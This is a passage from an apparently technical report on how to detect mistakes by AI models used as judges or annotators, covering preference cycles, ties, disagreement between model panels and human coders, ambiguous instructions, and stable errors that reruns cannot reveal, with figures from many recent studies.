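Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found no such link between cycles and accuracy. Their three judges chose between long answers to questions, and each matched the human preference 68% or 69% of the time. Yet GPT-4o violated transitivity (the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C) in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%. Many of the human preferences came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, which are noisy and may hide real differences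 in accuracy. Still, on this evidence the cycle rate would have been a poor guide to which judge to use.

A change that improves a judge can also produce more cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared judges that explained their reasoning before each verdict with judges that gave only the verdict. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with human preferences, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.0% to 76.2%, but it also raised the share of triples that broke transitivity from 21.8% to 23.4%. For GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.3% and violations from 2.2% to 2.6%, although on RewardBench reasoning made GPT-4o slightly less accurate. On MT-Bench, an operator who chose the set-up with the fewest violations would have turned reasoning off and got a less accurate judge.

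### Violations caused by ties

Some published rates include more than strict cycles. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also counts a violation when a judge calls A and B a tie and B and C a tie, but prefers A to C. This can happen without any mistake. If A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, the judge may notice only the larger difference between A and C.

Brocai and Becker report that ties cause 85–90% of transitivity violations. They attribute the figure to a 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, apparently *TrustJudge*, which first appeared in 2025. The text of *TrustJudge* says only that most violations come from ties, and a chart gives the breakdown for Llama 3 judges. The figure depends on a definition of transitivity violation that includes ties. It doesn't apply to the cycles Gupta and Kumar counted, because their judges could not declare a tie.

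Many of the ties in *TrustJudge* are reversals, because its baseline procedure has the judge compare each pair in both orders and records a tie whenever the two verdicts differ. When two answers are close, the judge can reverse its verdict, and the resulting tie can create a transitivity violation. An operator who counted reversals and violations as separate warnings would therefore count much of the same evidence twice.

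Wang, Song and colleagues remove most of these violations without human help. They add up the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss across the two orders, and take the outcome with the highest total. The share of four-answer sets with a violation fell from 11.7% to 2.8% for GPT-4o, and from 32.4% to 8.1% for the small Llama 3.2 3B. Each set contains four triples, so these rates are not comparable with rates per triple. Agreement with the reference verdicts also rose, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama. Some of that gain may come from having fewer ties, because the scoring counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference verdict is not a tie.

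Wang, Zhang and Choi got a similar result by averaging the probabilities from both orders before picking a winner. For Llama 3.1 8B with reasoning, violations fell from 23.4% to 4.0%, and accuracy rose from 76.2% to 80.0%. Where the judge's probabilities are available, it makes sense to average them first and consider human review only for the violations that remain.

### Which verdict is wrong?

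A cycle doesn't show which of its verdicts to correct. If the three answers have a true order, one or two of the verdicts are wrong. They can't all be wrong, because that would reverse the true order and produce no cycle.

Suppose the judge that is right on 90% of pairs compares every pair in 1,000 separate triples. Its 3,000 verdicts contain 300 errors. About 90 of the triples are cycles, and the 270 verdicts in them contain about 99 errors. Reviewing all the cycles would catch a third of the errors by checking 9% of the verdicts, nearly four times as many as checking the same number at random. But this assumes that the judge's errors are independent and equally likely on every pair.

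The Bradley-Terry model, in which close pairs are harder, gives a different error rate. For any three answers, it makes the two directions of the cycle equally likely:

$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C)$$

One of these cycles has one wrong verdict and the other has two, so on average half the verdicts in a cycle are wrong. A cycle's direction gives no clue to the true order, so the reviewer has to judge the answers afresh, as with reversals. Many of the answers will be close in quality.

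Software can remove the cycles, but that doesn't make the ranking right. One method reverses as few verdicts as possible to eliminate every cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, reversing any one of the three verdicts is enough, and each choice puts a different answer first. Gupta and Kumar compared this kind of repair with ranking the systems by their share of wins. The repair improved agreement with the human ranking of the eight systems for one judge, worsened it for another and left it unchanged for the other two. In both cases where agreement changed, only one pair of systems out of 28 had swapped places.

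Checking for cycles also takes many judge calls, and many uses of AI judges can't produce cycles at all. In the 10,000-answer example, the judge gives each answer a single score, and such scores can't form a cycle, however bad they are. To find cycles, the operator needs at least three answers to the same question and a verdict on every pair. Three answers need 3 comparisons, eight need 28 and sixteen need 120, and asking in both orders doubles each number. Gupta and Kumar used 40,320 calls for their comparisons, but only 3,840 when the same judges scored each summary directly.

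A person also takes longer to review a cycle than a single pair. At the pace of Feng and colleagues' annotators on hard pairs, checking all three verdicts would take about half an hour.

The operator can save some of that time by considering what the verdicts are for. If the aim is to pick the best answer and one answer beats all the others, cycles among the rest don't affect the choice. If no answer beats all the others, the leading answers are part of a cycle, and a reviewer can compare just those. If the aim is a full ranking, recording close answers as ties will often be enough. If a cycle remains after the operator swaps the answer order and repeats the comparisons, it is a better candidate for human review, and the reviewer should start by checking whether the instructions say how to weigh the criteria.

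## Does disagreement between judges reveal ambiguous cases and unclear instructions?

Reversals and cycles are contradictions within one judge. Disagreement between several models judging the same item is a different kind of evidence, and its closest precedent is disagreement among people. Researchers have traditionally labelled text by asking several people to label each item, keeping the majority label and treating the others as mistakes. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) recounts that Aroyo and Welty challenged this practice in 2015, arguing that annotators may disagree because they interpret a text differently rather than because they have failed at the task. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) and Plank (2022) also questioned whether every text has one correct label, and Plank called such disagreement human label variation. If models disagree about the same texts as careful people do,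 an operator can find those texts without paying anyone to read the whole collection.

### Do models and people disagree on the same texts?

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on tasks from 14 published political science studies, with 100 texts from each. Every task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacked the opponent or whether a United Nations speech treated climate change as a security threat. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and three people answered using the same written instructions, which political scientists call a codebook. The three people were the researchers themselves, doctoral students trained in political science but not in these tasks, and they did not discuss difficult cases. The work resembles an AI judge's pass-or-fail grading under a rubric, although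 none of the texts were AI answers.

The three coders agreed far more on some tasks than on others. Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among the coders, it ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament. On the seven tasks where it exceeded 0.4, the coders' average α with one another was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an average α with the coders between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the coders' average was 0.28, and the same models' averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

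To measure how divided the models were on a single text, Nakamura and colleagues used Gini impurity. If $p$ is the share of models that answer yes, then

$$\text{Gini} = 2p(1-p)$$

This is the earlier formula for the chance that two runs differ, applied to two models picked at random, with repeats allowed. It gives 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. With thirteen models, a 12–1 split gives 0.14 and an 11–2 split gives 0.26.

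| Tasks | Texts on which the coders agreed | Model disagreement | Texts on which the coders split | Model disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable (α above 0.4) | 565 | 0.075 | 135 | 0.250 |
| Less reliable (α below 0.4) | 440 | 0.085 | 260 | 0.239 |

Disagreement among the models was about three times as high on texts that divided the coders as on other texts. The pattern also held for three more tasks that used other researchers' original codebooks, although in one the link with the original coders' disagreements was not quite statistically significant.

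An operator can't tell from these averages what a flag would find, but two of the tasks allow a rough estimate. For each task, Nakamura and colleagues picked out the ten texts the models disagreed on most and the ten they disagreed on least. The published agreement rates imply that the coders split on 12 of the 20 texts with the most model disagreement, 2 of the 20 with the least, and 37 of all 200 texts in those tasks. Reviewing the tenth with the most model disagreement would therefore have found about a third of the texts that split the coders, roughly three times as many as random selection.

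Five political scientists who work on the two subjects labelled the same texts. Any two of them agreed 93% of the time on the least contested texts but only 60% of the time on the most contested, where coin flips would agree 50% of the time. This is a serious problem for an operator who planned to send contested items to one expert and accept the answer.

The 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts, also disagreed more on texts where the models disagreed (0.38 against 0.24 on the Gini measure). But they were less reliable than the models overall, with an average α with the three coders of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts. Crowd workers would therefore probably be poor reviewers for a panel of recent models.

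Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the same texts divide both models and people because the text or the codebook is ambiguous. The overlap alone does not prove this, because a text can have one correct label and still be hard enough to confuse both groups. Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether six features of the writing, including length, rare words and negation, predicted disagreement. Only length was a significant predictor, and only for people, which could mean that the coders got tired or missed things. But some contested texts do look ambiguous. One speech calls climate change a grave threat to human survival but mentions no security institution, so its label depends on what the codebook means by a security threat.

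The link may also be weaker on other tasks. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. An AI judge with a two-way scale matched the winning label 75.5% of the time when only two of the five people chose it, and 80% of the time when three or four did. That gain is small compared with the rise in the corresponding human figure, from 0.47 to 0.69. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a finding by Ni and colleagues that models generally struggle to predict human disagreement. This is a reason to test a panel on a labelled sample before relying on it, although predicting disagreement is a different task from disagreeing with other models.

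### Reruns and reworded prompts

Many operators have only one judge. Nakamura and colleagues therefore used the seven open models to test whether a single model's instability could replace a panel. They ran each model ten times on every text at a temperature of 1 and recorded whether its label ever changed. Separately, they tried 64 versions of the prompt, made by including or leaving out each of six components, such as the definition and the classification rules. The prompt figures below are Gini scores for the more reliable tasks.

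| Model | Label changed on reruns: coders agreed | Coders split | Disagreement between prompts: coders agreed | Coders split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% | 0.041 | 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% | 0.084 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% | 0.037 | 0.135 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% | 0.186 | 0.173 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% | 0.072 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.058 | 0.157 |
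| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.053 | 0.161 |

Reruns helped with only the first three models. For the other four, the difference between the two groups of texts could easily be chance. Even Qwen2.5 14B, which changed its label six times as often on texts that divided people, did so on only 6% of them, so reruns would have missed nearly all of them.

Rewording the prompt worked for every model except Mistral. This makes sense if the difficulty is in how a text fits the rules, because a new wording can shift the boundary, whereas rerunning the same prompt does not. An operator with one judge should probably use extra calls to try different wordings before using them for reruns. Sixty-four wordings are too many for routine use, and it is unclear how few would be enough.

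### What happens when the instructions improve

If a codebook is causing disagreement, a better one should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one task, in which coders decide whether a Cold War memo to American leaders is mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. The original codebook stated that texts combining the two "may be hard to code" but didn't fully explain how to decide. The researchers describe the revision as having clearer definitions and rules, but the main change in the printed versions is four added worked examples, two of each kind.

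Agreement among the three coders rose from an α of about 0.27 to 0.64 when they classified the same texts again. Most recent models also agreed more with the coders, with several reaching 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse, perhaps because weaker models struggle to apply longer instructions.

It is uncertain how much the new codebook helped the three human coders. They had seen the texts before, and one of them had written the new codebook. Practice may explain part of their improvement, and nobody classified the texts twice under the old codebook for comparison. The crowd workers provide a better test because the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one codebook. Disagreement among the workers was 0.29 on the Gini measure with the new codebook, compared with 0.42 with the old one. Their agreement with the three coders was also higher, at 66% compared with 60%, but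 with only 22 workers this difference could be chance.

More agreement isn't always an improvement. Nakamura and colleagues warn against telling coders to answer "no" whenever they are unsure, which would produce plenty of agreement but hide every ambiguous text. In their experiment, the coders' new labels differed from the original study's labels about as often as they differed from one another, so the new codebook doesn't seem to have led the coders to label a different concept.

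*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes instructions that give too little context to show what their writer meant from instructions that rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives an example of the second kind from OpenAI's rubric for political bias in ChatGPT, which uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". Political traditions define these terms differently, so a judge has to choose one reading. If judges choose different readings, their disagreement can alert the operator to the unclear term, but the operator gets no warning if they all choose the same one.

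### Telling the causes apart

These results suggest a test for items on which a panel disagrees. The operator first removes the models that are too weak for the task. Nakamura and colleagues recommend excluding any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another. If the remaining models still disagree, the operator rewrites the instructions and has those models and a few people judge the items again.

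| Result | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Only the weak models disagreed | Weak capability |
| Capable models and people disagreed, but the rewrite ended it | Underspecified item |
| Capable models and people still disagree after the rewrite | Ambiguous item |
| People agree, but capable models do not | Too hard for the current judges |

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Human disagreement can therefore be ruled out, and where the two AI judges differed substantially from the human ratings, the judges were almost certainly wrong.

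*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), by contrast, used an AI judge to classify how chatbots responded when users disagreed with them. On the hardest distinction, the judge's agreement with an expert was 0.52 on Cohen's κ, which also corrects for chance. Two experts' agreement with each other was 0.54, so replacing the judge with a second expert would have barely improved agreement.

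The test can make a difficult item look ambiguous. Capable models and competent people may all disagree about whether a long proof is valid, and rewriting the rubric won't help, but the proof is still either valid or not. Before calling an item ambiguous, the operator should ask whether anything could settle it, such as running the code, checking the source or giving a specialist more time.

Whether an item is underspecified or ambiguous can also be a matter of choice. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give the example of a policy against "offensive language" that doesn't say whether quoting such language to teach about it is a violation. Adding one sentence to the policy would settle that. But if a policy requires outputs that encourage freedom and equality, any clarification has to favour somebody's understanding of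 those values. The operator can still clarify the policy, and the judges may then agree, but the people who disagreed before will not necessarily accept the result.

### Legal opinions and matters of taste

Legal interpretation shows a similar pattern. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators answered 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the opinion followed the text of a law or its purpose. Each question offered two opposing views and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". On average, a pair of annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time.

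Every model that Zheng and colleagues tested chose the third option more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and even more often when all three gave different answers. The models also tended to have difficulty with the same questions. Models agreed most with people on the same five questions where people agreed most with each other.

A "hard to say" answer reflects a model's own hesitation rather than disagreement between models, so an operator with a single judge can get another signal just by adding that option. The signal will include some false alarms, though. For most of the models, the most common mismatch with an annotator was that the model chose "hard to say" while the annotator took a side.

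Judges comparing answers to open-ended questions can agree about what each answer is like and still prefer different ones. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 50,013 pairs of answers and asked 21 AI judges which answer in each pair was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. In one pair of home workout plans, 8 judges preferred one plan and 11 preferred the other. (The researchers left out two judges with severe position bias.) All 19 agreed on which plan was more specific, and 18 agreed on which was more insightful; the remaining judge gave no consistent answer.

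Across the collection, two judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. This figure somewhat overstates agreement because it includes only comparisons where each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which removes many of the close ones. In a small human study of 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed, seven people also agreed more often on the attributes (92.8% of the time) than on the winner (57.6%).

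Much of this disagreement is therefore about priorities, as in the earlier example of the campus directions. Cao and colleagues also found that pairs of judges that agreed on every attribute they could be compared on, with at least 20 such attributes, still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. An item that divides judges this way is underspecified if the operator knows whether users want a short answer or a thorough one, and ambiguous if users disagree about which they want.

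The average also includes disagreements about facts. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Someone can usually settle a disagreement about accuracy by looking up the answer. Asking the judges for separate verdicts on a few attributes would therefore help an operator decide whether a contested pair needs a fact check or a rule about priorities.

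### Scoring a judge against a single label

To test whether a flag predicts errors, evaluators usually compare the judge's verdicts with one label per item, often a majority vote. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* cites Davani and colleagues (2022), who showed that majority votes can erase important differences between annotators. Majority votes on ambiguous items also create errors that no reviewer can fix.

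Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 answers in the earlier example are ambiguous, and that 60% of careful reviewers would pass each one and 40% would fail it. If the judge is as likely to pass each of these answers as a randomly chosen reviewer, it will contradict the majority label on about 400 of them, and the evaluator will count those as errors. A flag based on panel disagreement will tend to pick out the ambiguous answers, so it will be credited with predicting the judge's errors. But if the operator sends these answers to a single reviewer, that reviewer will also contradict the majority on about 40% of them. The flag passes the first test for a warning signal but fails the second, because a human reviewer does no better than the judge.

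On political science tasks, Nakamura and colleagues compared each model with one coder on texts where the other two coders disagreed. With three coders and two possible labels, that coder's label is always the majority label. On average, the models matched it about 66% of the time on the more reliable tasks and 65% on the others. A coder picked at random from the three would match it about as often, two times in three, although that figure is helped by the coder's own vote counting toward the majority.

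Guerdan and colleagues point out that making people choose one label can also create disagreement between raters who see an item the same way. Suppose every reviewer and the judge think a comment could reasonably be called either toxic or not toxic. If most reviewers pick "not toxic" and the judge picks "toxic", the evaluator records a disagreement. They prove that forced choices alone can't reveal which ratings people considered reasonable, unless the options include one, such as "maybe", for items where both labels apply.

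*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proposes letting raters mark every rating they find reasonable and scoring the judge against that set. It compares this approach with the usual one on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. The usual approach sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one the proposed approach selected.

When people agree very little, comparing a judge with them may not expose a useless judge. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a model can replace a human annotator, using a margin that widens as people disagree more. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and the paper recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The test may also reject a useful judge. When the annotators belonged to two groups with different views, a judge that followed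 the smaller group rarely passed.

If the operator wants an overall figure, such as the share of answers that pass, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ passes and 0 if it fails, and let $A_i$ be 1 if the answer is ambiguous and 0 if it is not. The pass rate $\theta$ then lies between the value it would have if every ambiguous answer failed and the value it would have if every one passed:

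$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-A_i)Y_i \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(1-A_i)Y_i + A_i\big]$$

If 6,000 of the 9,000 clear answers pass and the other 1,000 are ambiguous, the pass rate is between 60% and 70%.

People can estimate how many of 10,000 answers are ambiguous without reading them all. Panel disagreement gives a first guess for each answer, and people then check a random sample to correct the total. For example, the panel might mark 1,200 answers as ambiguous, including 60 in a random sample of 500. If people check that sample and find only 50 ambiguous answers, the panel overcounted by 10. The sample is a twentieth of the whole, so the overcount across all 10,000 answers is about 200, and the corrected total is about 1,000. The sample has to be random, so the operator can't have people review only flagged answers.

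The range can be wide enough to change a conclusion. Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to a study of which countries describe climate change as a security threat. They judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen speech segments to be ambiguous, even under a refined codebook. An estimated effect could change from positive to negative depending on how they labelled those segments. Two standard methods that assume one correct label for each segment gave much more precise estimates.

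### Choosing the remedy

Whoever writes the instructions should review underspecified items in batches, because one missing rule may explain many of them, and then test the revised wording on new items. Nakamura and colleagues suggest starting with a small random sample, then moving to items on which the models disagree, and revising the instructions until clearer wording no longer helps.

When judges disagree about which attributes matter most, the operator can directly set how much each one counts. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute verdicts and learned the weights from labelled examples. Average agreement with the reference labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. In a separate test with four judges, 256 labels from each data source were enough for gains of 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points. Listing six important attributes in the prompt worked less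 well than weighting them for three of those judges and about equally well for the fourth.

An ambiguous item needs several human opinions, and the operator should record how the votes split as well as the majority verdict. If 60% of careful people would pass an answer, a majority vote of three reviewers will fail it 35% of the time, and a vote of five will fail it 32% of the time. Adding reviewers is a slow way to identify such a small majority, and the operator may not want to go by a bare majority anyway. Oesterling and colleagues argue that when people disagree because they hold different values, the developer has to deliberate about how to accommodate those values, since majority voting can silence minority views.

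People also disagree because some have misunderstood the task. For example, the reviewer in Lim and Neo's audit did not count a changed comment as an edit. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control for these cases. More opinions from people who have misread the instructions would add to the confusion.

If the judges are too weak, the operator can try a stronger model first and then an expert. Expert time is expensive, and the annotators who worked with Zheng and colleagues each needed more than an hour for a single case. An expert is worth the expense when the item has an answer that training or careful checking can find, such as whether a proof holds or a citation supports a claim.

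## Which mistakes leave no inconsistency to detect?

Reversals, cycles and panel disagreement all depend on variation between runs or between models. A judge that makes the same mistake every time produces no reversals, and if the other models make that mistake too, the panel doesn't disagree either. Such errors are common. In the image-editing audit, for example, 62% of GPT-5.5's errors persisted when the order was swapped.

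### Why reruns miss stable errors

Rerunning a judge varies the random part of its judgment, such as which word the model picks next, but doesn't change what the model learned in training. If a judge favours long answers, the longer answer wins on every run, even when the order of the answers is swapped, because swapping them doesn't change their length. If the training data repeated a popular misconception, the judge may mark a correct answer wrong on every run.

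Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on an item with probability $q$ each time it runs. By the earlier formula, two independent runs differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, which doesn't change if $q$ and $1-q$ are swapped. Items that the judge gets wrong 2% of the time and 98% of the time therefore both produce conflicting verdicts in about 4% of pairs of runs. Rerunning the judge measures how consistent its verdicts are, but not whether its usual verdict is right. Consistency is a sign of accuracy only to the extent that the judge's usual verdicts are right more often than wrong.

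A judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with humans. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each scored 300 responses three times on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of responses, and Qwen did so on 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated only weakly with the average human rating, at 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama scored responses 23 points too high on average and Qwen almost 10 points too high, and rerunning either judge would usually have repeated the inflated scores.

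### Self-agreement on exam questions

Exam questions have known answers, so they allow a direct test of whether consistent answers tend to be right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The students asked a model each question 50 times. Ding measured self-agreement, the share of those 50 answers that matched the most common one, and checked whether the most common answer was correct.

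Ding made twelve comparisons across three model sizes, two exams, and prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. The correlation between self-agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was lowest for the full-size GPT-4.1 on the science questions, where the model's self-agreement was also highest.

Ding's figures for the science questions also show how an escalation rule would have performed. The rule accepts an answer if at least 80% of the runs agree on it and sends the rest to human reviewers. The last two columns are calculated from Ding's results.

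| Model | Answers accepted | Wrong among accepted | Wrong among escalated | Share of all errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% | 71% |

With GPT-4.1, people would have reviewed 23% of the answers and found 29% of the errors, which is barely better than random selection. The rule worked better for the mini model with step-by-step reasoning, where reviewing 41% of the answers would have found 61% of the errors.

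The 48% error rate among GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers is not a reliable estimate for current judges. The exam questions were hard, and GPT-4.1 got 52% of them wrong overall. The students also wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model version. When Ding repeated part of the test on 48 questions with a fixed version, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did (89% against 82%) but were no more accurate. Ding also suspects that a few of the official answers are ambiguous or wrong, which would make some correct answers look like stable errors.

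A smaller check on newer models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the science questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The corresponding error rate was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model that was slightly more accurate on these questions. The check used 48 questions with ten answers to each, so the percentages are uncertain.

Some of the agreement came from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content across orders on only 56% of questions, and the mini model's on only 35%. Both models also chose option D less often than the others, whatever it contained. Varying the presentation would therefore expose some errors that look stable on plain reruns.

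Ding also compared self-agreement with two other warning scores, using 50 science questions and GPT-4.1 mini. One was the model's stated confidence, averaged over ten requests. The other, called P(True), was the probability the model assigned to "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Self-agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence had the best (lowest) area under the risk-coverage curve, at 0.30 against 0.44 for self-agreement, but only 39 of the 50 questions yielded a usable confidence figure. With so few questions, the test can't establish which score is best.

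The review step can fail even when the signal works. Ding simulated a system that passed low-agreement questions from smaller models to GPT-4.1. The system reached at most 36% accuracy, while using the mini model for every question reached 40%. GPT-4.1 was no better than the mini model on the test questions, so passing it the difficult ones did not improve accuracy.

### A smaller share of errors in a much larger group

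In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which made far fewer mistakes. Despite the title, the models were again answering exam questions, this time in finance. The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant details. They made three variants of each kind and measured how closely the model's answers to these matched its original answer.

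Across 23,170 of these comparisons, the models were wrong 2,014 times, or 8.7%. Of those errors, 60% were in the high-consistency group. Zhang and colleagues rightly present this as a blind spot in any check based on agreement, but the high-consistency group also contained 90% of all the answers. Its error rate was 5.8%, compared with 33.7% in the low-consistency group. If people reviewed only the low-consistency tenth, they would find 40% of the errors, about four times as many as in a random tenth.

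These figures are more encouraging for an operator than the headline suggests, although 60% of the errors would still be missed. The gain over random selection is much larger than for GPT-4.1 on the science questions. The studies differ in models, subject and method, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. One plausible reason for the larger gain is that Zhang and colleagues changed the questions between runs, while Ding's students mostly repeated them.

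Zhang and colleagues also report that a stricter threshold hardly helps. Raising the required consistency from 0.5 to 1 reduced the share of answers that were both consistent and wrong only from 7.2% to 5.05%. This is largely because each comparison involves only four answers. On the multiple-choice questions, a three-to-one split scores 0.59, so any threshold between 0.6 and 1 accepts the same answers. A stricter threshold might help more if there were more variants of each question.

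### What happens as models improve

Stable errors may become a larger share of the total as models get better. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, trivia and science questions. They counted an error as stable, or "self-consistent", if the model's standard answer and 15 random samples all had the same meaning and were wrong. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

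A larger model in this study was therefore more accurate, but a check based on reruns would have caught a smaller share of its remaining errors. Tan and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest misconceptions that are common in training data, or biases from the later stage of training, when models learn from example answers.

Judges also become more consistent as they improve. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. The more accurate judges reversed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places, with a correlation of −0.957. The reversal rate was 32% for the small Qwen3 1.7B and between 12% and 15% for MiniMax's models. Swapping answers therefore flags fewer items for review when the judge is more accurate.

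Tan and colleagues tested several error detectors on inconsistent errors and on self-consistent ones, where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop is almost guaranteed, because self-consistent errors by definition leave no variation to measure. More informatively, methods that don't rely on variation also did worse. The AUROC of P(True), which asks the model how sure it is of its answer, fell from between 0.67 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.75. Models tend to rate their repeated wrong answers as correct, so asking how sure they are can't fully make up for the lack of variation.

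### How many independent votes does a panel have?

A different model may not make the same systematic error as the first. This is the main argument for panels, and its strength depends on how independent the models' errors are.

To measure this, record a 1 for each item that a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item that it gets right. Let $r$ be the average correlation between these records across all pairs of judges. If $k$ judges have similar error rates, the variance of their average error is $(1+(k-1)r)/k$ times the variance for one judge. For $n$ independent judges, it would be $1/n$ times. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

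$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If the judges' errors are unrelated, $r$ is 0 and each judge counts as one vote. If all the judges make exactly the same errors, $r$ is 1 and the panel counts as one vote in total. The formula comes from survey research, where researchers learn less from interviewing ten neighbours than ten people from different places.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

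$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} = 2.18$$

independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would help very little, because the formula can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2.56 here.

The panel's majority verdict was hardly worth the extra cost. It was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

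All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. On the 681 disputed items, the majority verdict was wrong 36.9% of the time. Escalating every disputed item would find about 251 of the 280 errors, or 90%, but people would have to review 68% of all items. In the 10,000-answer example, that would be 6,800 answers for a team that has time for 500.

Kohli also gives the error rate for each pattern of votes, so readers can see what happens if reviewers start with the most divided items.

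| Judges behind the winning label | Items | Wrong | Total share of items reviewed | Total share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 168 | 53% | 17% | 32% |
| 6 | 176 | 39% | 34% | 56% |
| 7 | 159 | 35% | 50% | 76% |
| 8 | 178 | 21% | 68% | 90% |
| All 9 | 319 | 9% | 100% | 100% |

The size of the majority helps a team choose which items to review. At the error rate in the top row, a team with 500 review slots would find about 265 errors, compared with 140 if it picked items at random. But this takes nine calls per item, which is a lot for roughly doubling the number of errors found.

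A reviewer may be unable to correct some of these errors because the items are ambiguous. Kohli drew a third of the items from those that divided the annotators most. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and 36 of these came from that third. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the same label as the panel on the 51 items, so a single reviewer would often have chosen it too. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

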